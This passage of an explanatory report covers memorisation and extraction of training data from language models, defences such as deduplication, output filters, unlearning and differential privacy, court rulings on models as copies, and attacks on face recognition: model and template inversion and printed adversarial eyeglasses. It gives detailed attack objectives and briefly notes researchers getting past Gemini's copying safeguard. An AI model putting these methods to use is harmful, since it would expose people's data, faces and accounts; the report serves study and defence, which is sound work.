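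A private record may also occur only once in the training data. That lowers the risk but does not remove it, since GPT-2 output the contact details of private individuals. The experiments with planted secrets suggest that the risk is greater when a company trains a small model on its own customers' records over several passes.

### Removing duplicates before training

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from the training data, is probably the cheapest remedy. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Models they trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

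Deduplication does not protect text that occurs only once. Programs that look for exact copies also miss quotations within longer articles and editions with different spelling. Deduplication can't help a model that is already trained unless the developer retrains it.

### Blocking copied output

An output filter compares a model's answer with an index of protected text and blocks close matches. The provider can add new titles to the index without retraining the model. In Ahmed and colleagues' early tests, a safeguard of this kind sometimes stopped Gemini from returning text, but they later got past it.

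In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed that even a perfect filter for exact copies of training text lets slightly altered copies through. A stricter filter would catch more of these but would also block more legitimate quotations. Filters also don't protect open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

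### Making a trained model forget

The goal of unlearning is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text. Retraining without that text achieves this, but takes as much compute as the original training. Other methods use less compute by adjusting the existing weights, for example by raising the loss on the unwanted text while keeping it low on everything else.

Unlearning methods can leave much of the targeted information in place. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues studied methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, raised this to 83%.

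Unlearning changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change. For instance, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, rounding to the nearest tenth returns it to 0.5. A test of forgetting therefore has to include changes someone might later make to the model, such as rounding or fine-tuning.

### Limiting what one example can change

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. Private training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. The method is differentially private if adding or removing one example barely changes the probability of any result:

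Pr(result with the example) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result without it) + δ

This must hold for every data set, every example and every possible set of results, and also when "with" and "without" are swapped. The small number δ (delta) allows a slight breach of the limit. The main setting is ε (epsilon), and a lower value gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, one example can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 2 the limit is 7.4 times, and with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000 times, which guarantees very little.

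Suppose an attacker believes there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the training data. With ε = 2, nothing they learn from the model can justify raising that estimate above 88%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%.

The same guarantee limits extraction. A model trained without a given random nine-digit number has about one chance in a billion of producing it in one attempt. If the number is in one training example, ε = 2 keeps the chance below about 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

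In differentially private training, the developer calculates a separate gradient for each training example, shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total. Unusual strings tend to produce large gradients, so the shrinking affects them most. The noise hides what remains of any one example's influence, but also makes it harder for the model to learn.

Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a model with one billion parameters, from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). When Google prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training data, it found no detectable memorisation in the continuations. But Google said VaultGemma was only about as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

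VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and it weakens quickly if the same information occurs in more than one. The limit rises from 7.4 times to about 400 times for three sequences and to about 485 million times for ten. The guarantee is therefore strong for a phone number that occurs once but useless for a sentence that thousands of websites quote. It is also useless for a whole novel, which fills about 100 sequences even if the training data contains only one copy.

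### Does a model contain a copy?

A filter can stop a model from showing a book to its users, but the text may still be in the weights. Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can itself be an illegal copy.

On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs, brought by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court found that simple requests for a song's lyrics made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of them almost exactly. It held that the memorised lyrics in the model's parameters were copies, even in the form of probability values.

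The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that the European exception for text and data mining applied. It found that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. OpenAI is appealing and says the court misunderstood how its models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The company says the models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies for retrieval.

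A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London ruled mostly for Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, against the photo agency Getty Images. The judge held that an "infringing copy" must at some point have contained or stored the work, and found that the model had not (as described in Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*). This finding is hard to reconcile with the hundred or so near-exact training images that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion in 2023. But those were a tiny fraction of its training images, and a court has to decide on the evidence and the works before it.

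The London court did not decide whether training on Getty's photographs was itself illegal. Getty dropped that claim because it could not show that any of the copying had taken place in the UK, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Getty got permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026.

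The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still count as copies. The court found infringement in the training, the memorised songs, the offering of the model to the public and the model's output. It also ordered Suno to disclose its revenues so GEMA could claim damages. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that Suno plans to appeal.

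US courts have dealt mainly with training and output. In June 2025, judges in two cases, against Anthropic and Meta, found that training a language model can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Tests like those Ahmed and colleagues ran could give future claimants that evidence, but only for the books and models tested.

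Cooper and colleagues argued in their 2025 study of open-weight models that this variation makes it difficult for authors to sue as a group. A company's model might have memorised nearly all of one claimant's novel and almost nothing of another's. If a court treated a model as a copy, the developer could owe up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and the court could order it to destroy the model. Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed, because every download could count as distributing another copy.

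Who is liable may also depend on how hard a user had to work to get the text. Few readers would spend $120 and bypass a chatbot's safeguards to get an imperfect copy of a novel they could buy for much less. But Gemini produced three-quarters of the same novel for $2.44 without any bypass. In a separate case, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, though the court does not have to follow that advice.

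## Can a person's face be rebuilt from a recognition system?

An attacker can try to rebuild a person's face without a photograph of them in two ways. In model inversion, the attacker starts with a classifier that names particular people and searches for an image that the classifier labels with the victim's name. In template inversion, the attacker starts with the template that a system stores for an enrolled person and searches for a face that would produce it.

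A rebuilt face may be a near-copy of a training photograph, a likeness that people would recognise, or an image that only a machine matches to the victim. In most experiments, an attack counts as successful if a machine matches the image to the victim, so published success rates can include many images that nobody would recognise as the victim.

### Following the gradient to a face

In model inversion, the attacker starts with a blank or average image. They then repeatedly use the gradient to adjust every pixel so that the recognition system assigns a higher probability to the victim.

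Suppose a classifier distinguishes Ann from Bob in pictures of only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies the left pixel by 3 and the right pixel by −2, adds the results, and uses the logistic formula to turn the total into the probability that the picture shows Ann. A grey picture, (0.5, 0.5), gives a total of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The gradient of the probability is 0.71 for the left pixel and −0.47 for the right. Adding half the gradient to the picture changes it to about (0.85, 0.27) and raises the probability to 0.88. Further steps end at (1, 0), with a probability of 0.95.

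If Ann's real photographs were all close to (0.8, 0.3), this result would be a caricature of them. The search finds whatever most strongly distinguishes Ann from Bob, which may not be what she looks like. Because it finds one image to fit the whole label, it also tends to blend her poses and expressions instead of reproducing any one photograph.

Fredrikson and colleagues first used inversion to infer patients' genetic markers from a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They could try every possible value of a marker, but there are too many possible pictures to try them all. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) therefore uses the gradient to guide the search.

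The researchers used AT&T's collection of 400 black-and-white photographs, ten each of 40 people, and trained three models on seven photographs per person. The simplest was a softmax regression, which is a logistic regression with one output for each person. The other two were neural networks with one and two hidden layers. The attack started from an all-black image and took 1.4 seconds on the simplest model and between 11 and 22 minutes on the others. Images from the network with two hidden layers were noisy, so the researchers removed noise and sharpened the picture after every step to keep it looking like a face.

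They then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker compared a reconstruction with photographs of five people and either picked the match or answered that there was none. For the simplest model, 75% of all answers were correct, and workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was among the five. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The two networks produced fainter or blurrier faces, but workers still did at least twice as well as guessing.

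Because people judged the images, this is good evidence that the images resembled their targets. But this was an easy case, because choosing among five photographs is much easier than recognising a stranger in the street, and the models only had to tell 40 people apart.

The attack was also far slower without white-box access. Each picture had 10,304 pixels, so estimating one gradient through an API took about 20,000 queries. Attacking either neural network this way would have taken 50 to 80 days. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the simplest model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, their attack no longer produced a recognisable face.

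They did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding, and other researchers have since published inversion attacks that use only the top label. An attacker can also make fewer queries by adjusting fewer numbers. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) does this with eigenfaces, standard patterns that approximate a face when mixed in the right amounts. With 100 patterns, for example, estimating a gradient at two queries per pattern would take 200 queries instead of 20,000.

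### Searching only among realistic faces

The 2015 method fails on deep networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran it on three deep face classifiers and checked the resulting images with another classifier, which did not recognise the target in any of them. The images were adversarial examples, meaningless patterns that the attacked models still classified as the target.

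Their solution was to search only among realistic faces. They first trained a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a picture, on public photographs of other people. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell real photographs from generated ones, and its score pushed the generator towards realism. The attacker then leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the list of numbers, following the gradient to minimise:

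−(realism score) − 100 × ln(probability of the victim's name)

Raising the victim's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers the second term from 461 to 11, so the search strongly favours faces that the classifier labels as the victim. The realism score keeps the search away from meaningless patterns.

The researchers tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained the classifiers on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people and the generator on photographs of other people. The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the classifier, but the attacker had no picture of the target.

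| Classifier attacked | 2015 method | With a generator | Target among the judge's five best guesses, with a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 46% | 76% |

Faces made from the public photographs alone scored 0%, so the information about the targets came from the attacked classifiers. When the attacker had a photograph with the centre of the face covered, the score for face.evoLVe rose to 82%. But filling in the covered area without the classifier already scored 34%, because the uncovered part of the photograph gave clues.

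More accurate classifiers were generally easier to invert. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically, showing that the more a model relies on someone's features to predict their name, the more the name reveals about those features. A developer therefore can't easily prevent inversion without making the recogniser less accurate.

Differential privacy did little to stop the attack. The researchers found it hard to train a useful face classifier with differential privacy, so they tested the defence on handwritten digits. The attack still recovered information at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting. The guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in many photographs, as it is for text that recurs in the training data. If a person appears in 30 photographs, as in the CelebA test, ε = 0.1 for one photograph becomes ε = 3 for the person.

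Later methods improved the search. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) aimed to produce varied images of each person instead of a single image, and tested their method on faces and chest X-rays. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* trains the generator specifically for inversion. Some of the newest attacks have reported success rates above 90%.

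### Why a second classifier is a poor judge

These success rates are usually measured with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the attacked model. Zhang and colleagues used a different network for this test because an image might fool only the attacked model. But an image that fools one classifier often fools another trained on the same task.

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) gave a second classifier reconstructions that did not look like their targets. The classifier still assigned the target's name to 89% of them, compared with only 0.94% of ordinary photographs of strangers.

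They then re-scored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, asking it whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. This table gives five of the results, using the attacks' published abbreviations.

| Attack | Source of the public faces | Success according to the second classifier | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | Flickr | 91.4% | 28.4% |
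| IF-GMI | Works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | Same collection as the private photographs | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| LOMMA | Same collection as the private photographs | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| KED-MI | Flickr | 42.5% | 38.1% |

No set-up reached 80% when scored with Gemini. The two scoring methods could also rank models' safety differently. Against one attack, a network called MaxViT looked about 12 points safer than ResNet18 when scored with the second classifier, but nearly 2 points less safe when scored with Gemini. Developers who rely on the usual test could therefore choose the wrong defence.

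Gemini was fairly accurate on real photographs, correctly matching 94% of pairs showing the same person and wrongly matching 4% of pairs showing different people. If it makes errors at the same rates on reconstructions, the 28.4% it gave PPA corresponds to a true match rate of about 27%. Ho and colleagues also report that Gemini's answers agree well with human judgments. Zhang and colleagues' scores of 28% to 46% came from the older kind of judge and may also be too high.

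### From a stored template back to a face

Many face recognisers compare templates and have no separate output for each enrolled person that an attacker could use to search for that person's face. An attacker who steals someone's template has to reconstruct the face from it.

The attacker needs a working copy of the recognition software, but not its parameters. They run a large number of public face photographs through the software and save the template it produces for each one. They then train a second network to produce the photograph from the template. Once trained, this network can turn a stolen template into a face it has never seen.

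Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, attacked an open-source version of Google's FaceNet by training a network to reconstruct face images from its templates. They also trained a face generator on about two million photographs to supply more examples. For their best results, they trained the reconstruction network first to match each photograph pixel by pixel, then to match the features that another network extracts from it.

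The researchers compared each reconstruction with the photograph used to make the template and with other photographs of the same person. The table shows how often the system accepted the best network's images at a threshold where it wrongly accepts 1 stranger in 1,000.

| Test photographs | Reconstruction against the same photograph | Reconstruction against another photograph | Real photograph against another photograph |
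|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (from the web) | 95.20% | 58.05% | 97.33% |
| FRGC v2.0 (frontal) | 73.76% | 38.39% | 94.30% |

The same-photograph test is more relevant to a login, because the system compares the image with the template the attacker stole. The lower rates suggest what would happen if the victim had enrolled with a different photograph in another system that used the same recogniser. In a separate identification test, 93% of reconstructions led to the right person in a gallery of 994 photographs, even though the gallery held a different photograph of them. Someone who stole templates without names could therefore use a collection of named photographs to identify the people they belonged to.

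The login rates would be lower under NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) covers impersonation at such high-security thresholds. Mai and colleagues fed their images directly into the recognition software. A real attacker might have to hold a print or screen up to a camera, and liveness detection could stop them.

Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel have studied these more realistic conditions in a series of papers. They reconstructed faces in 3D, which lets an attacker choose the angle of the head, and showed the results to cameras as printed photographs and on screens. They also tested images on recognisers other than the one that produced the template, and studied attackers who had only part of a template. Among newer papers, *LBFTI* (2026) aims for finer facial detail, and *GMoE-FTI* (2026) presents a method meant to apply more generally.

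### How each kind of image harms the victim

A recovered training photograph exposes everything in the picture, which might include an injury, a uniform or another person. Recovery seems most likely when the training set is tiny. In *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), researchers attacked classifiers trained on only 10 or 40 photographs, of which one or four showed the target. Using the classifiers' parameters, they produced some close matches to the actual CelebA photographs. The test for matches can give false ones, which were common in an experiment with 40 photographs of everyday objects and animals.

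A likeness reveals less than a photograph about any particular occasion, but it can still identify someone. In the attack by Fredrikson and colleagues, the attacker starts with only a person's name and ends up with a face to look for. If the classifier recognises patients at a clinic or members of a banned organisation, the likeness also links that face to sensitive information.

If a machine accepts an image as the victim but a person would not, the image reveals little about the victim's appearance, though it may let an attacker into their account. The false positives that make inversion look more successful as a privacy attack could therefore be useful for impersonation. But they would have to fool the system protecting the account, and Ho and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on the same people.

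### Encrypting and replacing templates

A system that uses ordinary encryption has to decrypt a stored template before comparing it with a new one. Two photographs of the same person give slightly different templates, such as (0.80, 0.60) and (0.79, 0.61), and a good cipher turns even a tiny difference into completely different output. An intruder may be able to copy the template while it is decrypted, or steal the key. Some phones reduce this risk by keeping templates and keys in separate secure hardware. Homomorphic encryption allows comparison without decryption, but it requires more computation, and anyone with the key can still recover the template.

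Cancellable templates use a secret transformation that preserves enough similarity for matching. Suppose a bank rotates the template (1, 0) by 90 degrees and stores the result, (0, 1). It then rotates a new template, (0.8, 0.6), by the same angle to get (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.8, the same as before the rotation. If someone steals the stored template, the bank can choose another angle and derive a new template.

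A thief who also knows the angle can rotate the template back, so practical schemes discard some information. *SlerpFace* (2024), which presents its own protection method, cites one scheme that reduces templates to binary values and another, MLP-Hash, that passes them through a network with random weights. If a binary scheme stores only whether each number is positive, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) become identical. The thief can't tell which was the original, but the system also becomes less accurate at telling people apart. Mai and colleagues considered this trade-off too severe for practical use at the time.

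Discarding information doesn't necessarily prevent impersonation, because an attacker needs only a face that matches closely enough after the transformation. Researchers have attacked cancellable templates by exploiting the similarity they preserve. Replacing a template also can't undo an earlier theft, because an attacker who has already reconstructed the face can try the image on other systems where the person is enrolled.

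### When does a model count as personal data?

The GDPR, the European data protection law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This clearly includes a template linked to a customer's account. It is less clear whether the law covers a trained model, because the model's parameters contain no separate record for each person.

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national regulators apply the law consistently, whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that not all of them are. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for everyone in its training data: that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or not.

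Regulators must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can access than for one anybody can download. The EDPB lists model inversion among the attacks a developer could test for, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

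The board also says that a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set, such as one that mimics someone's voice, can't be anonymous. A classifier that names the people it was trained on seems to fit this description even if nobody can invert it. A recogniser that only produces templates is a harder case, because its training photographs may show people it will never be asked to recognise. For such a model, the answer depends heavily on how the inversion test is judged. Using a second classifier as the judge could make the risk look much greater than it is, although even Gemini's 28% for PPA would be hard to call insignificant.

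Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in July 2024, concluding that large language models do not store personal data, so people cannot exercise their GDPR rights, such as the right to erasure, against the model itself. Its paper did not cover face recognisers. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reads the EDPB's opinion as a disagreement with Hamburg, and predicts that national regulators will still reach different conclusions because the opinion leaves so much to be decided case by case.

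## How do printed eyeglasses make a recogniser take one person for another?

An attacker wearing patterned eyeglass frames can pass as another person without reconstructing that person's face or knowing what it looks like. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) tested frames that cost about $0.22 to print. Three of its four authors, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, wore them in front of a camera. In one test, a recogniser identified Bauer as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of the photographs of him.

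The attack with printed frames was a white-box attack, because the researchers calculated each pattern from the recogniser's parameters. They also attacked a commercial service they couldn't inspect, but only with digitally altered pictures.

### Moving a photograph into another person's class

The method starts from earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network label it as almost anything. Suppose a recogniser takes a photograph *x* and returns *f*(*x*), a list with one probability for each enrolled person. The attacker wants the answer *h*ₜ, which has a 1 for the target and a 0 for everyone else. They look for the change *r* that minimises:

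|*f*(*x* + *r*) − *h*ₜ| + κ|*r*|

The first term is the distance between the recogniser's output and the one the attacker wants. If three people are enrolled and the second is the target, an output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 1.07 away from (0, 1, 0), and an output of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) is 0.37 away. The second term is the size of the change, and the constant κ (kappa) sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it small. The altered picture's pixel values must also stay within the normal range.

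The attacker finds *r* by gradient descent, adjusting the pixels step by step as in model inversion.

Sharif and colleagues replaced the distance with the softmax loss for the target's class *c*ₜ, which is lowest when all the probability is on the target. In its usual logarithmic form, this loss falls from 3.0 to 0.05 as the target's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95. To dodge recognition, the attacker instead maximises the loss for their own class.

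When the researchers let the attack alter any pixel on the face, every attempt at dodging or impersonation succeeded. The average change to a pixel was only 1.7, too small for most people to see. But nobody can recolour their skin that precisely, and printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the change.

### Confining the change to the frames

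The researchers therefore changed only the pixels covered by a pair of thick-rimmed glasses, about 6.5% of the picture, or roughly 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels. They also dropped the penalty on the size of the change. Anyone can see the pattern, but people often wear glasses, and a wearer can blame a misidentification on chance.

In a simplified case, the wearer's logit is 3 higher than the target's. Changing one frame pixel can shift the difference by only 0.04, which is too little to change the answer. But if the attacker changes 100 frame pixels and each change favours the target by 0.04, the difference shifts by 4 and the target leads by 1. If these are the only two people enrolled, the target's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.73.

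In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the attacker has to recalculate the gradient after every step. The researchers stopped after 300 steps. In digital tests, dodging with the frames alone succeeded every time on all three recognisers. Impersonation also succeeded every time on the two smaller ones, and in 91.67% of attempts on the largest, which could recognise 2,622 people.

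### Making the pattern survive printing

A pattern that works on a screen can fail on paper. If printing and photographing the 100 pixels weakened their effect by a third, they would shift the difference by only about 2.7, and the recogniser would still identify the wearer correctly. To prevent this, the researchers added further requirements to the calculation.

The pattern first has to work on more than one photograph, because the wearer's pose and expression change. The researchers took a set of photographs of each wearer, called *X*, and minimised the sum of the losses over all of them. Suppose the wearer's score leads the target's by 3 in each of three photographs. One pattern shifts the difference by 8, 2 and 2, and another shifts it by 4 each time. Both shifts total 12, but the first pattern succeeds on one photograph and the second on all three. With two people enrolled, the summed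 losses are 2.63 and 0.94, so minimising the sum selects the second. The researchers also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees at each step, since real glasses slip.

Neighbouring pixels should also have similar colours. Cameras don't reliably capture sharp differences between adjacent pixels, and a speckled pattern looks less natural. The researchers measured roughness by total variation:

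TV(*r*) = Σ √[(*r*ᵢ,ⱼ − *r*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (*r*ᵢ,ⱼ − *r*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

For each pixel, the formula squares the differences from the neighbours in the next row and the next column, adds the squares and takes the square root. A pixel of 0.5 with neighbours of 0.8 and 0.9 contributes √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5. A pixel in a patch of solid colour contributes nothing.

The last requirement is that a printer can produce the colours. The researchers printed a palette covering a fifth of all colours, photographed it, and reduced the result to a set *P* of 30 representative printable colours. The non-printability score of a pixel is the product of its distances from all the colours in *P*:

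NPS(*p̂*) = ∏ |*p̂* − *p*|, for every *p* in *P*

Suppose a printer can produce only three shades of grey: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0 × 0.3 = 0, because it exactly matches a printable shade. A pixel of 0.55 scores 0.004, and pure white, at 1.0, scores 0.08. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

Printers also reproduce many colours inaccurately, so the researchers recorded how each requested colour printed. If a request for 0.7 prints as 0.6, an attacker who wants 0.6 would request 0.7. The researchers made this correction after calculating the pattern.

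The complete objective for impersonation is to find the *r* that minimises:

Σ softmaxloss(*f*(*x* + *r*), *c*ₜ) + κ₁ · TV(*r*) + κ₂ · NPS(*r*), summing the loss over every *x* in *X*

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much of the pattern's ability to fool the recogniser the attacker gives up for smoothness and printability. The researchers set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25, so a change that raises the total variation by 1 is worth making only if it lowers the other terms by more than 0.15 in total. These values worked, but the researchers couldn't try many others because one pattern could take more than four hours to calculate on a laptop.

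Later data support the printability term. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), the same team analysed all the photographs from a second round of physical tests. The odds of fooling the recogniser were about a third as high for the least printable patterns as for the most printable.

### Three recognisers and three wearers

Parkhi and colleagues trained the largest recogniser, which had 39 layers, on about 1,000 photographs of each of 2,622 celebrities. None of the researchers were among those celebrities, so it was no use for testing real glasses. A recogniser that wasn't trained on the wearer's face always identifies the wearer as somebody else, which would make dodging meaningless. Impersonation is also a harder and more realistic test if the recogniser has been trained on the wearer's face.

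The researchers therefore built two more recognisers by keeping the first 37 layers of the original and training a new final stage on about 40 photographs per person. One covered ten people, five from their laboratory and five celebrities, and correctly identified 97.43% of test photographs. The other covered 143 people, the three wearers and 140 celebrities, and correctly identified 96.75%.

Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from a Canon camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs in each of five sessions. They used the photographs from the first session, taken without the frames, to calculate the patterns. They then printed the patterns on glossy photo paper, cut them out and attached them to real glasses. In the other four sessions, the wearer tried to dodge each recogniser and to make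 it take them for a randomly chosen person.

| People known to the recogniser | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
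| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the photographs in one session. For instance, 5 successes in 31 photographs would give Sharif's 16.13% as Clive Owen. Without the frames, the recognisers had identified all three wearers correctly in every photograph.

### The effect of a confidence threshold

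The first impersonation column gives results for a recogniser that always names the most probable person, however low that probability is. An operator can instead reject any answer below a set probability. For the ten-person recogniser, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.85, which rejected every ordinary impostor in their test data and still accepted 92.31% of genuine users.

With a threshold, the pattern must put the target more than narrowly ahead. In the two-person example, a probability of 0.85 requires a lead of about 1.73 instead of 1, so the attacker would need 119 pixels instead of 100.

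The threshold cut Bauer's success as Jovovich by almost half, because the recogniser gave her an average probability of only 0.78. It had no effect on the two perfect impersonations and blocked both of the weak ones. The researchers suggested that success in one photograph in six might be enough to get into a system that allows unlimited attempts. That applies only to a system without such a threshold, since none of those photographs would have passed it.

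The 143-person recogniser was harder to secure. At the chosen threshold of 0.90, it accepted about 1 in 250 ordinary impostors, which is 40 times the rate NIST allows. Raising the threshold until it accepted no impostors would have rejected more than half of the genuine users.

### What the wearer takes

If the glasses work, the system gives the wearer the target's name and permissions, and its records would then show the target in a place they had never been. Sharif and colleagues suggest that someone could use this to confuse the police, by making surveillance systems in distant cities report the same person.

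The attacker doesn't need a photograph of the target, because the developer trained the recogniser on the target's photographs and its parameters already contain the necessary information. The objective for computing the pattern uses only photographs of the wearer, although Schneier (2016), in *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems*, described the glasses as "printed with elements of other people's faces". Model inversion uses the same information to produce a likeness of the target, but the pattern on the frames need not look like anyone.

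This works only on recognisers with a separate output for each person. Against one that compares templates, the attacker needs something else to base the calculation on. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), people tried to fool two recognisers by having a pattern of light projected onto their faces. Calculating the pattern required a photograph of the target, but not the one enrolled in the system. Of 25 people who tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded on one recogniser and 21 on the other. Such a photograph is easy to get if the target is a celebrity or anyone else with pictures online.

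### Why some pairs fail

Raising the target's score above the wearer's isn't always enough, because other enrolled people's scores change too. Suppose the logits are 5 for the wearer, 2 for the target and 3 for a third person. A pattern lowers the wearer's to 3 and raises the target's to 4, which shifts the gap between them by 4, as before. If it also raises the third person's to 4.5, the recogniser names the third person, so the wearer dodges recognition but fails to impersonate the target.

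The researchers offered a similar explanation for the failures on the 2,622-person recogniser. With so many people enrolled, the route from one person to another may pass through several others. This can't explain why Sharif failed to pass as Clive Owen on the ten-person recogniser but succeeded as Carson Daly on the 143-person one. They could only suggest that some targets are especially difficult for some wearers to impersonate.

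Impersonation may be easier when the attacker physically resembles the victim. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) tested faint digital noise on Parkhi and colleagues' VGG-Face recogniser. Impersonation was easiest between people of the same gender, skin colour and age, and hardest between people of different skin colour. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) described a physical attack other than printed eyeglasses that worked only when the attacker and victim shared such attributes.

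The eyeglass results fit this pattern only partly. Bhagavatula, a 24-year-old South Asian woman, failed to impersonate Colin Powell, who was 79. (The paper calls him white, but he was Black.) But she usually succeeded in impersonating Sharif, a Middle Eastern man of her own age. Bauer, a 41-year-old white man, usually succeeded in impersonating a white woman. Six pairs are too few to separate the effects of gender, age and skin colour.

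Sharif's own glasses may also have affected the results. With frames of the normal size, he couldn't dodge the ten-person recogniser in any photograph, so the researchers gave him frames that covered 10% of the picture. They suspected that the recogniser had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photographs. If so, Bhagavatula's 88% is less impressive, because her target was Sharif and any pair of glasses might have helped her.

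But that can't be the whole explanation. For the 2018 tests, the team added pictures of everybody wearing glasses to the training data. With the 2016 method, Sharif still couldn't dodge three of the four new recognisers at all.

### What three authors in one room can show

These results are good evidence that the attack is possible with a printed object, since one convincing success is enough to prove it. The researchers chose the targets at random, and a program decided whether each photograph succeeded, so they couldn't favour easy targets or judge the results generously.

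These tests are poor evidence of how often a stranger would succeed. The wearers knew exactly how the attack worked and may have unintentionally held their heads in positions that helped it. They wore the glasses under the same conditions as in their first photographs. Both recognisers shared their first 37 layers, so the tests cover only one way of turning a face into numbers. The researchers acknowledged that street cameras would be harder to fool because light and distance vary.

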